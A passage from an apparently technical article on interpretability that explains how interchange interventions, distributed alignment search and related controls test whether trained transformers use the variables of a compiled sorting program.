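For both input and output weights, the predictions had a typical cosine of 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled pairs. The mixtures are therefore real but incomplete, as the predicted direction accounts for only 36% of the squared length of the actual weight vector.

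The experiment is seriously limited as a model of ordinary training because the dense layer never learned to predict text. It was trained only to reproduce the output of an existing layer of sparse neurons, so it had to represent what those neurons compute. A dense model that learns from text has no such target and might divide the computation into different features or use another method altogether. The experiment also covers only one layer of a very small model trained on children's stories.

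The models for a closer test already exist. Korznikov and colleagues trained and released an ordinary dense transformer with 1,024 neurons per layer, on the same stories in the same order as the Sparse Transformer. The two models predict text about equally well. The formulas for a and b need only shared inputs, so they would apply to this pair too. The weights would be harder to compare because each model has learned its own residual stream, and a cosine between the two streams would again be meaningless without a map from one to the other.

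## Testing whether a trained model uses the program's variables

If two models perform the same task, a researcher can compare their outputs without mapping one model's activations to the other's, even when the models share no coordinates. This lets the researcher match features by treating the compiled program as a hypothesis about the trained model. For example, a program might sort a list by first working out each number's place. If the trained model sorts the same way, changing the places it stores should rearrange its output exactly as the same change would in the program. Two features match if they play the same causal role, even if the models use different directions or codes for them.

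### Copying a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention copies an internal value from one run of a model into another run on a different input. In the sorting program `sort_unique`, the variable to test is `target_pos`, which holds each number's place in the sorted list, counting from 0. A researcher who suspects that certain activations in a trained sorter hold this variable can check in four steps:

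1. Run the model on the list 5, 2, 3, 4 and save the candidate activations at all four positions.
2. Run the model on the list 3, 5, 4, 2 as far as the same layer.
3. Overwrite the candidate activations with the saved ones, and leave everything else alone.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with the program's output after the same replacement.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
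|---|---|---|---|---|
| List being sorted | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Its own places | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Places copied from the other list | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Output without copying | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Output the program predicts after copying | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the candidate activations have nothing to do with sorting, the output stays 2, 3, 4, 5. If they hold the numbers as well as the places, the model sorts the other list and again gives 2, 3, 4, 5. If they hold only the places, the output is 5, 4, 2, 3. The researcher has to copy the activations at all four positions, since copying just one could give two numbers the same place.

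The score for many such tests is the interchange accuracy:

```
interchange accuracy = share of pairs (b, s) for which
                       M(b, V ← s) = P(b, v ← s)
```

Here b is the input the model is run on, and s is the input that supplies the copied value. M(b, V ← s) is the model's output on b after the candidate V is set to its value from the run on s. P(b, v ← s) is the program's output on b after the same replacement of its variable v.

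Some pairs agree even if the researcher copies nothing. Two random lists of four different numbers have the same order one time in 24, so copying nothing scores about 4%. The score is much higher for a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the last digits carry a one when a model adds two-digit numbers, because two random sums agree on this about half the time. The model's ordinary accuracy is a second reference point, because a model that often sorts lists wrongly will also fail to match many of the program's predictions.

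If the predictions hold for every pair of inputs and for all the program's variables, separately and together, the program is a causal abstraction of the model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formalizes this by dividing the model's internal variables into one block for each program variable, plus a block of leftovers. Each program variable's block has a function that turns the block's values into values of that variable. The division is needed because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself locate a program variable in the network. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention supports a claim only about its effect under the tested conditions, and doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism.

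### Searching for the subspace

In the compiled sorter, the block for `target_pos` is six labelled dimensions. In a trained model it could be any subspace, so researchers often look for it with distributed alignment search (DAS). *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of arithmetic in the language model Llama, describes the usual version, in which the copy is

```
h′ = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)
```

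The activations h_b and h_s come from the two runs. The k columns of R are orthogonal unit vectors, and the formula replaces the part of h_b in the subspace they span with the corresponding part of h_s. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the model's output after this replacement match the program's, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and k beforehand, and measures interchange accuracy on pairs not used to train R.

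Unlike training an SAE, using DAS requires the researcher to specify the variable in advance. The researcher can also copy the activations of a few SAE latents, instead of a subspace, to test whether the SAE's dictionary contains the variable.

### One variable in two codes

Compression apparently replaced the one-hot code in the compiled `sort_unique` model with a single number, and cosine similarity treats the two codes as different. An interchange intervention copies six dimensions in the compiled model and one in the compressed model. If each model's next layer uses the copied values to arrange the numbers, both models output 5, 4, 2, 3, and the test counts the two codes as the same variable. Lindner and colleagues did not run this intervention, so the result is still a prediction for their compressed model.

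Before its first MLP layer, the compiled model stores each place w only as 1/(1 + w). Copying these values there also gives 5, 4, 2, 3, because the MLP layer converts them to the one-hot code. Copying them after the MLP layer does not change the output, because the next layer uses only the one-hot code. So the same dimension passes the test before the MLP layer but fails it after.

The size of the subspace, k, can also determine whether a search finds the variable. In the one-hot model, copying only along the direction that reads out the place, with weights 0 to 5, doesn't move a number from place 1 to place 3. It leaves 1.04 in `target_pos:1` and puts only 0.11 in `target_pos:3`, so the next layer still sends the number to place 1. A search restricted to k = 1 could therefore find the variable in the model with the numerical code but miss it in the one-hot model. Trying several values of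 k in both models is safer.

### Models trained to pass the test

Gupta and colleagues turned interchange interventions into a way of training. For most of the models in their benchmark, InterpBench, they assign each step of a Tracr model's program to one attention head or MLP layer in a new transformer, which also has spare components, and train the new model by gradient descent on the sum of three losses:

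```
L = L_swap + w · L_strict + L_task
```

L_swap penalises any difference between the two models' outputs after the same interchange is made in both, at a program step in one and at the component assigned to that step in the other. L_strict penalises the model if its output is wrong after values are copied into components that have no assigned step. L_task penalises ordinary mistakes. The weight w was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

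A small example shows why the middle term, L_strict, is necessary. Suppose the program computes 3x and then adds 2. The assigned component could hold 3x while two spare components hold x and −x, and the output layer adds all three. The spare values cancel out in ordinary runs, and also when 3x is replaced with its value from another input, so L_swap and L_task can't detect them. Copying a new value into only one spare component changes the output, which L_strict penalises. In the experiments, components outside the intended circuit often had large effects in models trained without L_strict, but little effect in models trained with it.

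For the 16 main models, training continued until both kinds of copy gave the correct output on every validation example. On inputs like those examples, each assigned component therefore carries out its step, and the output doesn't depend on how the spare components vary. Spare components can still contribute a constant. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with their averages, only the assigned components mattered, but when they set outputs to zero, some spare ones also mattered. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

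The losses don't determine how a component encodes its variable, so an MLP layer assigned to `target_pos` could write a one-hot vector, a single number or something else. Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning program steps to subspaces in future models, which would make the benchmark suitable for testing DAS and SAEs.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these single-task models have too few features to show superposition. A search that works on InterpBench could therefore still fail in a language model, where the variable may share its dimensions with many others. These models also don't show that ordinary training produces the program's variables, because they were trained to have them.

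### Maps that do the model's work

DAS assumes that a variable lies in a linear subspace. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this assumption. They applied an invertible function φ to the activations of both runs, copied some coordinates of φ(h_s) into φ(h_b), and used the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation.

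They proved that if φ can be any invertible function, some φ gives a perfect match between almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
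- the network solves the task.

Sorting shows how this can happen. Every list has its own activation, so φ can identify the list and compute the places. After the copy, the inverse of φ has to turn the numbers 3, 5, 4, 2 and the places 3, 0, 1, 2 into an activation. No real list has this combination, so the inverse can assign it any unused activation, including one that makes the later layers output 5, 4, 2, 3. The network can therefore pass the test even if only φ computes the places.

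Sutter and colleagues showed that such functions can also be learned in practice. They trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in being both equal or both unequal:

```
(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)
```

The hypothesis was that the network first computes the two inner equalities. With a linear map, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With a reversible neural network as φ, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the variables were. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on networks with random weights.

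They then tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about John giving Mary a drink. The variable was whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A non-linear φ reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The experiments go beyond the theorem, because it covers only networks that can do the task and these models can't.

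Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly if they allow only linear maps, but they learn almost nothing from a match if they allow any map. They have no agreed way to choose a level of complexity in between.

### Generalisation and the case for linear maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the main reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem, and even grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some φ matches the two, since φ gives a researcher control over the output. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. For example, if a network really has a variable for "these two are the same", a researcher should be able to find it using pairs of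 shapes and then use it to predict the network's answers for pairs of arrows.

The evidence from Pythia supports this reply, because interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that Sutter and colleagues had not used to fit φ. A researcher looking for `target_pos` could likewise fit the map on lists of numbers up to 50 and test it on lists with larger numbers. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. φ did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on which inputs the researcher holds back.

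Geiger and colleagues also see some justification for linear maps, since later layers can easily use linearly available information. They knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can learn non-linear codes. In networks trained to repeat sequences, researchers found that a vector's direction stored the symbol and its size stored the symbol's position. Two occurrences of the same symbol therefore lie on one line, so a linear subspace can't separate them.

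Linear maps also tracked learning better in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer φ scored nearly 100% both before and after that point, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear representations, but they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have done part of the task.

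### False matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to be linear is not enough to rule out false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output.

Consider a model that adds two-digit numbers, and suppose we want to know whether it has a variable for carrying a one. Let an activation contain two numbers, c and t. The first is 1 if the last digits carry and −1 if they don't, but nothing later uses it. The second is normally 0, but the later layers would add 10 to the answer if it rose above 1/2 and subtract 10 if it fell below −1/2. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so their activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Copying along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives

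```
(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)
```

The answer changes from 91 to 81, as it should if the model had a carry variable and we had switched it off. Copying in the opposite direction adds 10, and copying between sums with the same carry leaves the answer unchanged. Interchange accuracy is therefore 100%, although the model adds without using either number.

In this example an ordinary DAS direction is enough. If c were only ±0.4, copying along any single direction would move t by at most 0.4, too little to change the answer, but a general linear map can amplify the difference. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions if the inputs are well enough separated, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

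They found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B on two-digit addition. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates found one. When the researchers removed those two dimensions from the activations, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use those dimensions for addition, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

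The same kind of map also fit rules that no competent model should follow. In Pythia-1B, it appeared to reveal a variable that makes a verb singular after "man" and plural after "woman". In Llama, it could use the difference between carrying and not carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10. Running the search with an absurd program is therefore a useful control. If the absurd program scores as well as the real one, the score is not evidence that the model uses either program's variables.

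Another check is to look at where unmodified activations lie. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the false matches, the sentences' activations differed along one direction while the output changed along another. The equivalent test in a trained sorter would check whether activations for numbers that belong in place 3 already lie in the region that makes the later layers send a number to place 3.

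Untrained networks are another useful control, even for simple methods. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, sorted their activations into four clusters, and estimated how often the process moves from one state to another. When the visible symbols gave strong clues to the hidden state, the estimates had an error of 0.114 for trained models and 0.120 for untrained ones, so recovering the states was not evidence of learning. With weaker clues, trained models had a lower error than untrained ones (0.221 against 0.271).

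### Models that use another algorithm

A trained model may solve the task without using the program's variables. For example, the sorter that Weiss and colleagues trained apparently worked by counting tokens. A search for `target_pos` in such a model should fail at every layer. But a search could also fail even if the model does use the variable, because the researcher chose the wrong layer, used too few dimensions or wrongly assumed that the variable was encoded linearly.

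It is better to write a second program for the other algorithm and test its variables as well. Suppose the model sorts by counting, and one of its variables is the number of 3s in the list. We can run it on 3, 5, 4, 2 and copy in only this variable from a list that contains two 3s. The model should then behave as if the list had five entries, and fill its four output positions with 2, 3, 3, 4. No single variable in the program that uses places would produce this change. If the copy produces the predicted output and no search for `target_pos` succeeds, the researcher has evidence for a different algorithm instead of just a failed search.

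The two hypotheses need testing on the same model because a match with one doesn't rule out the other. Earlier work that Sutter and colleagues cite found that many algorithms can match the same network. The most informative pairs of inputs are those on which the programs predict different outputs.

With the decompiling method of Huang and colleagues, researchers don't have to guess the program in advance. The method requires each layer-normalisation step to behave almost like a linear function, which Huang and colleagues found tends to be true in models that generalise to longer inputs. When it succeeds, it produces a short list of variables that researchers could look for in other models. It failed on the models that didn't generalise, which Huang and colleagues think use more entangled mechanisms. Such models may not match any short program, although the failure of one method doesn't prove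 this.

Partial matches are harder to interpret. If a model sorts by places but always misplaces the number 7, a program with that exception built in would match it perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler program, without the exception, may still be the better explanation, because it may predict more about new cases and lets us say that the model has misrepresented the place of the 7.

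### No complete study in a large language model

No published study appears to have found a compiled model's variables in a large language model trained only on ordinary text. The parts of such a study exist separately. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* looks for the variables of a hand-written algorithm in Llama, and concludes that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. But that algorithm is not a compiled transformer, so the paper does not test whether a compiled model's features appear in Llama.

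Vergara-Browne and Soto come closest to testing this, but they put the program's variables into GPT-2-large by further training. To make the model rely on the variables during that training, they kept the part of each activation that carried them and replaced the rest with values from another example. Afterward, noise in that part harmed the model much more than noise in random directions, so the variables mattered. This is a weaker test than copying particular values and checking for particular outputs. On unfamiliar inputs, results were poor for the counting program, but for a program that checks brackets, accuracy on strings three times as long was 98.5%, compared with 88.6% after ordinary further training.

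A complete study would need a task that the language model can already do. Vergara-Browne and Soto's three tasks would not have qualified, because GPT-2-large scored at most 0.1% on each before they trained it. Sorting short lists could be suitable for a more capable model, but the program would have to change. In `sort_unique`, every position has access to the whole list. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at the first number can't depend on later numbers and therefore can't store the first number's final place. The model also writes its answer one token at a time. A more realistic program would wait until the end of the list, then repeatedly find the smallest number it had not yet written.

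The researcher could compile this program and use the same pairs of lists to test the compiled model, a compressed version, a small trained sorter and the language model. Each model would need its own search for a subspace, but the predicted outputs would be the same for all of them, so differences in width wouldn't matter. A language model may split a long number into several tokens, so the researcher would have to decide which token to search for each variable.

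In the language model, the search should use a linear map and try only layers and subspace sizes chosen in advance. The test should include numbers and list lengths not used in the search. The same search should fail on a copy of the model with random weights and on a program with an absurd rule. Removing the subspace should make the model much worse at sorting, but removing a random subspace of the same size should not.
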